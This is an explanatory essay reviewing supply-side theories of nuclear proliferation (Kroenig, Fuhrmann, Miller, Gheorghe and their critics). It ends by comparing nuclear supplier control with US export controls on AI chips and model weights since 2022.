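# Supply-side theories of nuclear proliferation and the control of AI chips and models

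## Kroenig's theory of why states help others get the bomb, 2009–2010

Supply-side theories of nuclear proliferation explain the spread of nuclear weapons by states' ability to obtain the technology, through foreign help or their own industry. Demand-side theories explain it by states' reasons for wanting the weapons. A state presumably needs both the wish and the means, so both kinds of theory can be partly right, but they imply different remedies. If states build bombs largely with imported technology, the countries that make the technology can slow the spread by restricting what they transfer. Since 2022 the United States has also applied this remedy, supplier control, to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and researchers and officials have debated extending it to the trained models.

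The two main supply-side works on nuclear weapons are by American political scientists. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) covers help that leads fairly directly to a weapon, and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) covers civilian nuclear trade.

### Bomb material and the rules on trading it

A nuclear bomb needs a core of fissile material, which states can get in two ways. The first is to enrich natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share, today usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5 percent, while weapons designers want about 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can produce both. The second way is to use plutonium, which forms inside a reactor as uranium fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant chemically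 separates the plutonium from the spent fuel, and it can then go into new fuel for civilian reactors or into bomb cores for a military programme.

Both routes are therefore dual use, with civilian and military purposes, and a state can build either kind of plant without declaring an interest in weapons. Kroenig (2009) writes in *Importing the Bomb*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, that getting the material is the hardest step towards an arsenal. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that just 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for a basic device.

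Two arrangements govern the nuclear trade. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. All other members renounce the weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters, formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree on common guidelines for what to sell and on what terms, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export law.

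### From demand to supply

For decades most scholars of proliferation studied demand, meaning why states want nuclear weapons. The standard account, Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), distinguishes three motives: security against an armed rival, pressure from domestic lobbies such as the nuclear establishment, and international norms that attach prestige or shame to the bomb. Others added the ruling coalition's economic strategy or how leaders see their nation's identity.

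Such accounts have trouble explaining states that wanted the bomb badly and never got it. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, returned to capacity as an explanation. They built a data set covering three stages on the way to a weapon and found that richer and more industrialised states were more likely to acquire one. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke followed in 2007 with a quantitative study that sorted the causes into opportunity and willingness. Both studies measured what a country could do at home but not what it got from abroad. In 2009 Gartzke and Kroenig made the case for a supply-side research programme in a special issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and Kroenig added help from abroad as a variable.

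Kroenig asked why states give others sensitive nuclear assistance, and whether it helps the recipients get the bomb. He defined such assistance as state-sponsored help with the design of nuclear weapons, with weapons-grade material, or with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The definition excludes reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, bombers and missiles.

### Who gives, and to whom

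States that supply nuclear technology risk arming a future enemy. In *Exporting the Bomb*, a short Cato Institute paper that condensed the book, Kroenig (2010) explains why they take this risk with an argument about military power. He calls the conventional explanation, that poor countries will sell anything for money, "essentially incorrect."

In Kroenig's theory, a state is powerful relative to a potential nuclear state if it could invade that state with ground troops. Such a state has much to lose when the other gets the bomb. It can no longer intervene there at a tolerable risk, and its threats to do so lose credibility. Because it has troops to send, a regional crisis can draw it in. It must spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on the new nuclear state. Allies with their own arsenals need its protection less, so it loses influence over them. A weak state suffers none of these losses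 because it never had these options. It may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a stronger rival. *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (Kroenig 2009) uses the same point to criticize both sides of an older debate over whether more nuclear states would make the world safer or more dangerous. Neither side had considered that the answer might differ from state to state.

From this Kroenig derived three conditions under which a state is likelier to provide sensitive assistance:

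1. The supplier is weak relative to the recipient, in the sense that it could not project military force over the recipient's territory.
2. Supplier and recipient share an enemy, whom the new arsenal would constrain.
3. The supplier does not depend on a superpower for its security. Superpowers can project force almost anywhere, so proliferation anywhere costs them something, and they lean on their clients not to export.

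In Kroenig's theory, only a shared enemy gives a state a positive motive to help another get the bomb. Relative weakness removes a reason to refuse, and independence from a superpower removes an obstacle. Without a shared enemy, one would expect a weak and independent state to be indifferent.

France's help to Israel fits Kroenig's theory best. In 1958 the Israeli programme consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor at Nahal Soreq. Over the next seven years France built a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel had assembled its first weapon. France was fighting an insurgency in Algeria supported by Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser, who also led the Arab coalition against Israel. An Israeli bomb would constrain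 Egypt. The United States had turned down Israeli requests for help and tried to stop the French. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, a summary of a talk by Kroenig, mentions a 1963 American intelligence estimate that warned of a regional clash escalating into one between the superpowers, a worry France did not share.

Wellerstein (2012), a historian who says he distrusts quantitative models, nonetheless concluded in a review of *Exporting the Bomb* that the French archives support the theory. The third condition still requires some interpretation, because France belonged to NATO throughout and one has to judge how far it relied on American protection.

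The Soviet Union's help to China fits the theory less well. From 1958 to 1960 Moscow sent key components for an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant and trained Chinese technicians. The two countries shared an enemy in the United States, and the Soviet Union depended on no other power. But George Michael, in a review of *Exporting the Bomb* for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, points out that it could have sent troops into China. Under the theory, the second condition, a shared enemy, must have outweighed the first for a while. Moscow soon ended the help, and by the late 1960s it was considering an attack on the arsenal it had helped to create. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan, with which it shared an enemy in India, a bomb design and, by Michael's account, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. In return, Pakistan gave China centrifuge technology that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen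 in Europe.

From 1987 to 2002, Khan supplied enrichment technology from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and he also gave Libya a bomb design. These transfers are hard to classify as state or private. Kroenig calls them state-sponsored "according to any reasonable definition of the term", citing evidence that heads of state and army chiefs backed them, though many accounts treat Khan as a rogue who ran a private business. Kroenig proposes that the motive was strategic and that Pakistan, estranged from Washington after the Soviet war in Afghanistan, wanted to make trouble for the United States by strengthening its adversaries.

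Wellerstein accepts that people high in the Pakistani state were involved but doubts that a single strategic logic explains their involvement. Pakistan's government was fractured, and a sum too small to matter to a national budget can matter a great deal to an official or a scientist. Michael similarly objects that money held Khan's network together across several continents. Kroenig's theory depends on the state deciding as one actor. Historians can check that assumption in the archives for France around 1960, but not yet for Pakistan.

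### The test of the supply argument

Kroenig (2009) published the statistical test in *Exporting the Bomb*, an *American Political Science Review* article that preceded the book. Its data set covers 1951 to 2000. *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a notice from IGERT, the American graduate-training programme that supported the research, describes the design. Kroenig paired capable suppliers, meaning nuclear-armed states and states that had mastered parts of the fuel cycle, with all the non-nuclear states they might have helped. He then looked for what distinguished the pairs in which the supplier gave help.

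Kroenig's results matched his predictions for all three strategic conditions and did not support economic explanations. He argues that states sometimes earn money from such transfers, but not where the sale would undermine their own security. Some of the largest deals brought in little or nothing. The Soviet Union, for example, "loaned" China its components. *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), a post about the article on the political scientists' blog Good Authority, adds that NPT signatories were less likely to supply such help, and that a superpower's guarantee both lowers a client's demand for the bomb and makes the client less willing to export the means of building one. The book gives the example of Argentina, which considered selling Libya a reprocessing plant in 1985 but dropped the deal under American pressure.

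How much can such a test bear? Kroenig's list of cases, below, comes to fourteen supplier–recipient pairs in half a century.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Bomb by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | reprocessing, enrichment | yes |
| Israel | 1959 | France | reprocessing, weapon design | yes |
| Japan | 1971 | France | reprocessing | no |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | yes |
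| Taiwan | 1975 | France | reprocessing | no |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | reprocessing | no |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | reprocessing, enrichment | no |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | reprocessing | no |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment | no |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | reprocessing | no |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | no |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | reprocessing, enrichment | no (first test 2006) |

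France accounts for five of the fourteen pairs, and France and China together helped seven of the twelve recipients. Neither joined the NPT until 1992, after all the French and Chinese help on the list had begun. The finding about signatories may therefore reflect the behavior of two governments that stayed out of the treaty more than any restraint the treaty imposed. The weak evidence for money as a motive also depends on how one measures it. National income and trade figures cannot capture a payment to an individual, which is Wellerstein's objection again. Michael adds two cases, North Korea's help to Syria and Russia's to Iran, in which cash seems to have been the main motive.

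### Whether the help works

There were reasons to doubt that nuclear help leads to nuclear weapons, though the claim may sound too obvious to test. Alexander Montgomery had argued in 2005 that blueprints and parts are of little use to a country without tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers acquire only by running a weapons programme. A centrifuge rotor turns at about 300 metres per second, and inexperienced teams wreck many of them. Iraq spent billions of dollars trying one enrichment method after another between 1981 and 1991 without building a bomb.

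In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig replies that foreign help can transfer tacit knowledge. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped to equip was fully working. Help also supplies proven designs, cuts costs, and shortens the period in which other states can notice a programme and press for it to end. The United States had few options left by the time its intelligence agencies understood the scale of the Israeli effort.

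The statistical analysis covers 1945 to 2000. Its main sample has 5,901 country-years, each representing one state in one year, from 156 countries. Nine states acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

Kroenig used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying the time until an event. The hazard is the risk that a state acquires the bomb at a given moment, if it has not done so already. The model takes the form

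hazard = baseline hazard × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …),

where each x is a trait of the state, such as having received assistance (1) or not (0), and each β is a coefficient to estimate from the data. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives a hazard ratio: how many times higher the risk is, at a given moment, for one group than for another. With all the control variables in the model, the coefficient for assistance is 2.093. Since e^2.093 ≈ 8.1, a state that has received help runs about eight times the risk of an otherwise similar state that has not, a rise of 711 percent.

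| Sample | Coefficient (standard error) | Hazard ratio | Rise in hazard | Approximate 95% range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states, no controls | 3.323 (0.951) | 27.7 | 2,674% | 4.3 to 179 |
| All states, with controls | 2.093 (0.641) | 8.1 | 711% | 2.3 to 28 |
| States with a weapons programme | 1.478 (0.694) | 4.4 | 338% | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 2.552 (1.029) | 12.8 | 1,183% | 1.7 to 96 |

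The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors. For the matched sample, Kroenig writes of a rise of "more than 1,200 percent", which is slightly higher than the printed coefficient implies.

A hazard ratio multiplies a baseline risk, which is tiny here because there were only nine acquisitions in 5,901 country-years, or roughly one in 650. If a state without help has a 0.1 percent chance of getting the bomb in any one year, a state with help has a 0.8 percent chance, eight times as high. Over twenty years the chances add up to about 2 percent without help and 15 percent with it, which is a large difference but still leaves most recipients without a bomb. The list of cases is consistent with this, since nine of the twelve recipients had no nuclear weapon in 2000.

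The wide ranges come from the small number of events. A Cox model estimates its coefficients only from the moments when an event happens, by comparing the state that has just acquired the bomb with all those that have not. There are at most nine such moments here, in thousands of country-years, and the full model has nine explanatory variables. That is at most one event per variable, while the usual rule of thumb is around ten. Such sparse data can support the claim that assistance and acquisition go together, perhaps strongly, but they cannot establish the size of the effect and are a poor basis for ranking one cause above another.

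Kroenig knew he had few cases, so he ran many checks. He added his variable to the earlier models of Singh and Way and of Jo and Gartzke, left out control variables one at a time and tried other types of model. Assistance stayed significant throughout. He also tried other dates of acquisition, which depend on how acquisition is defined. Scholars traditionally used the first nuclear test, but Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, observes that analysts have increasingly used the point at which a state has enough fissile material for a bomb. Kroenig uses the first explosion or, for states that did not test at once, the first assembled weapon. Two of his three positive cases, Israel in 1967 and Pakistan in 1990, are dated by the first assembled weapon, which is more conjectural. Changing the dates did not affect the result, which is plausible because in both cases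 the help came well before any date one might choose.

The finding also held when Kroenig dropped China, Israel or Pakistan from the data one at a time, but not when he dropped any two of them, according to a footnote in the article. Kroenig finds this unsurprising, because only one recipient that went on to get the bomb then remains. That is fair, but it also means that the statistical evidence depends on three cases and offers little support to a reader who doubts two of them.

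Assistance went to states that were already likelier to get the bomb. Industrialised states make up 75 percent of the country-years with assistance and 23 percent of those without. States in a lasting military rivalry make up 76 and 27 percent. Kroenig therefore matched each country-year with assistance to a similar one without it. This brought the two groups close together on both measures, and the estimated effect of assistance grew. But matching can only balance what has been measured, and a government's determination to have the bomb is hard to measure. A determined government will look for a supplier and also work harder at home. The model restricted to the 18 countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this problem. In that model, assistance is associated with a 338 percent rise in the hazard, less than half the figure for all states, as one would expect if part of the original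 association came from demand for the bomb.

The article's case comparisons are inconclusive. Kroenig presents Egypt as wanting the bomb and failing to get it because the Soviet Union and China refused to help, yet his own list includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing from 1980. The list also omits some help that arguably mattered. Wellerstein notes that Britain's part in the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the first American bombs, does not count as sensitive assistance under the definition, although Washington essentially accepted that it would lead to a British bomb.

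Industrial capacity is by far the strongest predictor in the model, ahead of foreign help. Kroenig counts a country as industrialised if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity, and such countries have a hazard about 31 times that of the rest. He reads this as further support for the supply side, which is right by definition, since domestic capacity is a form of supply. But the result is less encouraging for supplier control, because an exporter can withhold a centrifuge plant but has no such control over another country's steel industry.

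Kroenig concludes more broadly that scholars should spend less effort on who wants the bomb and more on who can build it, which goes further than his estimates support. In the same model, a lasting rivalry multiplies the hazard by about eleven, more than assistance does, and a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state cuts it by more than four fifths. Both estimates are less precise than the one for assistance and fall short of the conventional 5 percent level of significance, so he reports only modest support for demand-side explanations. But with only nine events, imprecise estimates are weak evidence that the effects are small.

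Kroenig also tested milder forms of help. Countries that had received foreign assistance with a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that the NPT's bargain might be working, with states giving up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology. Fuhrmann's work on peaceful nuclear assistance soon contradicted him.

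## Fuhrmann on peaceful nuclear aid and the critics of supply-side theory, 2009–2019

Fuhrmann studied what he calls peaceful nuclear assistance, the transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how for civilian use. Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance leaves out this trade, which includes research reactors, power stations, fuel and the training of scientists. In *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann (2012) examines why states provide this help and how it affects the spread of nuclear weapons. He had addressed each question in a separate article in 2009.

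### Civilian aid as statecraft

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) argues that suppliers use civilian nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. He tested this argument on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found strong support for it. He found very little support for the rival idea that suppliers follow nonproliferation norms, which should lead them to favour customers with a good record on weapons.

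From 1957 to 1979 the United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in Tehran, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, shielded rooms where technicians can separate plutonium. Fuhrmann writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a short summary of the book's argument, that Washington wanted to strengthen its alliance with Tehran and influence Iranian policy on oil prices. The alliance ended with the 1979 revolution, but Iran kept the equipment. Between 1988 and 1992 it secretly experimented with separating plutonium, using fuel pellets irradiated in the American reactor.

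Both Kroenig and Fuhrmann find that states help the enemies of their enemies, but they attribute different motives to the supplier. In Kroenig's theory, the supplier hopes that a new arsenal will constrain a rival, while in Fuhrmann's it wants influence over the customer and considers a bomb an unlikely side effect. The difference affects which countries' exports to worry about. In Kroenig's theory, powerful states have strong reasons not to help others get the bomb, but Fuhrmann's account implies that the United States has done so by accident.

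### From civilian aid to a weapons programme

Fuhrmann argues that peaceful nuclear aid makes a government more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it. Building a bomb takes physicists, engineers and people used to handling radioactive material. If foreign aid has already provided some of them, a weapons programme costs less and looks more likely to succeed, so leaders can consider starting one when a threat to the country's security gives them a reason. The same skills and equipment then help them finish it.

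In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance under cooperation agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially when they also faced security threats. The result held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and that suppliers should reconsider their nuclear exports. In his later book, which covers 1945 to 2000, he again found the effect strongest where an international crisis followed the aid.

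The agreements are an imperfect measure of aid, because a signed agreement may lead to a reactor, a few scholarships or nothing. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to sign many agreements. Its ambition would then explain both the aid and the weapons programme.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The finding supports Fuhrmann's argument with data that do not come from bilateral deals. But the fuel cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing, so this aid is closer to Kroenig's sensitive category than aid for a hospital's isotope reactor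 would be.

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) responded in *International Security* to the article Fuhrmann had published there, and Fuhrmann took part in the exchange. He and Kroenig had reached opposite results on reactors, partly because they measured different things. Kroenig examined whether foreign help with a reactor made a state more likely to acquire the bomb. Fuhrmann counted civilian nuclear agreements of every kind as they accumulated, and also examined the earlier decision to start a weapons programme. Kroenig's results imply that suppliers can sell reactors fairly safely if they withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, whereas Fuhrmann's imply that the risk begins with the reactors and the training.

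### India's 1974 test

India is an important case for Fuhrmann because it built its first nuclear device without appearing on Kroenig's list of states that received sensitive assistance. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe uses archives to reconstruct the deals behind that device.

India set up an atomic energy commission in 1948 under the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was good at making suppliers compete. France signed a cooperation agreement in 1951 and proposed a joint reactor. British officials worried that they were "running a bad third to the French and the Americans", and in 1955 Britain provided the design of India's first research reactor on better terms. That July, while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay, Bhabha accepted an invitation to Moscow. The Indians then left the Americans unsure what the Soviet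 Union had offered.

The most important reactor was CIRUS, a Canadian research reactor supplied under a deal completed in 1956. The United States contributed ten tons of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. American analysts recognized that India might have bought the heavy water elsewhere if it had not needed it so early. An American company, Vitro International, also helped design India's reprocessing plant at Trombay, apparently without needing an export licence. India refused to open its imported facilities to international inspectors and accepted only bilateral arrangements with its suppliers. It produced its first plutonium in 1964.

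China tested a bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India exploded its own device in May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. Fuhrmann's theory predicts this order of events, with civilian aid first, then a threat, then a weapons capability.

India falls on the border between the two theories because it also needed the reprocessing plant, and a private firm provided the help with it. Kroenig counts such help as sensitive only if a government sponsors it. Gheorghe also cites the minutes of a 1950 meeting as evidence that Indian leaders knew a "peaceful" nuclear explosive was essentially a bomb, so some interest in the military option may have come before most of the aid.

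Historians also disagree about the purpose of India's 1974 test. The Wilson Center's *The Imagined Arsenal* describes a range of views, from historians who see a long-term strategy behind the early programme to those who think domestic politics and foreign policy drove the test. Abraham and Ramana explain that India called the explosion peaceful partly because of where the plutonium came from, since Canada had set a condition of peaceful use.

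### Whether nuclear power leads to weapons

Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), accepts that a nuclear industry makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles that roughly cancel this advantage. An energy programme buys equipment abroad and has visible sites and staff, so foreign intelligence agencies watch it. It also depends on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off. Miller counted 31 countries that ran power reactors but only 12 that made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common type.

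Miller counts a country as having an energy programme if it has a power reactor operating or under construction. The table gives his main comparisons.

| Comparison | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Same, counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
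| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions, 1945–2000 | 29% | 8.9% |

The top row shows a higher rate of weapons programme starts in countries with nuclear energy programmes, but it is based on few cases, with four starts in 780 country-years with an energy programme and eleven in 5,418 without. One of the four is Iran, where work on the only power plant had stopped by the time the weapons programme began. When Miller controls for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with energy programmes have 40 percent higher odds of seeking the bomb, but the difference is not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by about seven in the same model. The estimated effect of nuclear power is negative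 in seven of his nine models and is not statistically distinguishable from zero in any of them.

Miller acknowledges that having so few events gives his tests low statistical power. He replies that a strong effect would tend to appear as large positive estimates with wide margins of error, whereas most of his are small and negative. That is a reasonable argument against nuclear power being a major cause of proliferation, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. The figures on completed bombs are weaker still, because they depend on one judgement about North Korea, which Miller codes as having no energy programme. Coding it the other way changes the success rates to five in ten with an energy programme and two in seven without.

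The intelligence figures come from sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries. Analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with energy programmes, getting about 37 percent of those assessments right, compared with 33 percent of the others. They erred towards alarm, which is also a problem for anyone trying to hide a weapons programme. The sample may be biased, because governments choose what to declassify and may prefer to keep their worst mistakes secret.

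Taiwan best illustrates dependence on suppliers. At a 1977 meeting on American demands about its nuclear programme, most officials wanted to accept them. They expected nuclear plants to provide half of the island's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada also warned that it would withhold reactors unless Seoul dropped plans for a reprocessing plant. Both governments gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They also depended on American military protection, so one cannot attribute their decisions to the fuel alone.

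Energy programmes did not prevent proliferation where the pressure was weak. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all acquired nuclear weapons while they had such programmes. The United States never imposed sanctions on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when it put other interests first. South African leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions on their country, which were also aimed at apartheid.

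Miller's results do not refute Fuhrmann's, because the two scholars measure different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements, and more than twenty countries in his data signed agreements related to nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. Miller leaves out research reactors, though one of them made the plutonium for India's test. Fuhrmann also analysed nuclear power agreements separately and found that they too are associated with a higher chance of seeking weapons. Miller suggests that the restraints work mainly on large programmes. Losing a national electricity supply does far more harm than losing a training agreement, and small programmes attract less attention. If so, modest aid could be riskier than a large nuclear power programme, which is surprising but consistent with both sets of data.

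The two also recommend different export policies. Fuhrmann wants suppliers to require that customers not build their own enrichment or reprocessing plants. Miller warns that customers may turn to suppliers that do not require this, such as Russia, and that the United States would then lose its influence over those customers. He would rather the United States sold more reactors and used quieter pressure against such plants.

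### What suppliers got in return

After India's 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers required recipients of nuclear aid to join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has missed the benefit of these conditions. Case studies of government decisions show that the offer of technology helped persuade states to join the NPT, and members then had more to lose if they later tried to build a bomb.

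This objection is hard to test with Fuhrmann's method. He compares states that received more aid with states that received less, but a stronger treaty can restrain both groups, and the comparison would miss that effect. The agreements he studies also date from both before and after suppliers tightened their terms. Fuhrmann had already doubted how well rules restrain a determined customer, citing Iran, Iraq, Libya and South Korea as states that got around them fairly easily. But none of the four had a bomb when he wrote. Their cases show that a treaty member can cheat, but they don't show that membership made no difference.

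### What states can do without help

Supplier control assumes that buyers cannot easily make the withheld technology themselves. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp argues that this is wrong for the gas centrifuge, because a country with fairly modest technical skills could build and run centrifuges on its own. It would need no reactor, and the plant would give off almost no signals outsiders could detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges at home did so without being noticed.

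The history of the standard centrifuge design supports Kemp's point that a few people can carry the knowledge. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. From 1958 to 1960 he reproduced the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia.

Iraq shows how a focus on foreign reactors can mislead observers. In 1983 the CIA judged that Iraq could have a weapons capability by the 1990s only if another country supplied a sizeable reactor fairly soon. Iraq instead pursued enrichment in secret, and Miller estimates that it was only a few years from a crude capability when the Gulf War ended the effort. Because Iraq acquired some of its enrichment technology abroad, the case is better evidence that states can switch routes than that they can do without suppliers. Pakistan's centrifuge programme also began with foreign technology,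 in the form of designs Khan had stolen.

Other critics think a bomb is harder to make than supply-side theories suggest, even with help. Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that success depends heavily on how a state manages its scientists. Rulers who interfere, demand quick results or promote loyalists over competent engineers can ruin a well-funded programme. Alexander Montgomery, who had earlier stressed tacit knowledge, argued in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign assistance can even impede a programme, because imported equipment may distract engineers from learning to build their own. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant, despite the Khan network's help.

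These criticisms all reduce the importance of foreign aid, but they are hard to reconcile. If Kemp is right, withholding centrifuges will not stop a moderately capable state, whereas Hymans and Montgomery suggest that many of the states that worry exporters would fail even with the equipment. If all three are right, supplier control would matter most for countries whose engineers can use imported technology but would take many years to develop a substitute. Kroenig's and Miller's results on industrial capacity suggest that this group shrinks as countries develop.

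### Competition among suppliers

Gheorghe's theory covers the whole market and has three kinds of actor: suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to block dangerous sales. Suppliers mainly want market share, so competition leads them to offer better technology, lower prices and looser conditions. Her main example is Bhabha's negotiations. Thwarters can stop this competition by organizing suppliers into a cartel that bans the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology, or allows it only under strict inspection. Buyers then gain nothing by playing suppliers off against each other.

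She argues that the great powers' ability to form such a cartel depends on how many of them there are and how intense their rivalry is. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union were too hostile to each other to form one. They tried to shape the market by selling reactors, which added to the competition. As relations improved they worked together, and from 1975 they helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven states got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave up its weapons.

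The timing fits her theory, but three periods and ten states are too few to separate the effect of the cartel from other changes. The NPT came into force in 1970, and Congress made sanctions against proliferators mandatory in the second half of the 1970s. The early total also includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which built their bombs before a nuclear market existed. The Indian archives give stronger support, since they show officials in several capitals improving their offers for fear of losing the sale.

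Her account also helps explain why Fuhrmann's suppliers so often took risks they might have preferred to avoid. A government that refused a sale could lose the customer to a rival without preventing the transfer. Gheorghe expects this problem to return as power spreads among more than two great powers, because each additional one makes export rules harder to agree on and enforce.

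## Chip export controls as supplier control, 2022–2026

Nuclear exporters had to organize a cartel before they could hold back enrichment technology, but advanced AI chips already came from a handful of companies when the United States began to restrict them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip policy in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment. Three are American, and the others are ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

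This concentration gives the United States power over chips that foreign companies make. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip falls under American export law if its maker used American technology, even if no American company designed or manufactured it. McGuire argues that nobody can remove American technology from the advanced chip supply chain. The first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, and the Biden administration later applied the same logic to China as a whole. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no comparable rule, since each member applies its guidelines through national law.

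### The comparison with uranium

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government would control chips rather than the other things AI needs. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is excludable, meaning that suppliers can keep it from others, because it comes from physical objects. Regulators can also measure compute, and large data centres are hard to hide because they contain thousands of chips and use a lot of electricity.

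The paper compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both are long, expensive and possible to monitor, and both need an input that is hard to produce. A chip corresponds more to a centrifuge than to the uranium, because it does the processing, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

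Sastry and colleagues also list ways in which the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot find them and inspectors cannot track them with the methods they use for uranium. Enriched uranium has few uses, but a capable AI model has many. The nuclear rules are a patchwork that governments built over decades, often after a crisis. The most serious difference is that anyone who obtains a trained model can skip the expensive training, whereas a bomb design is of little use without fissile material. Sastry and colleagues expect algorithms and hardware to keep improving, so that a given capability needs less compute every year. On this view, controls on compute mostly delay others from getting a capability, and governments need to use that time to prepare.

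### From the first controls to November 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. According to McGuire's December 2025 report, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, tightened the controls in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. In December 2024 the government also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data.

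In its last week, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained shut out. The rule also put export controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

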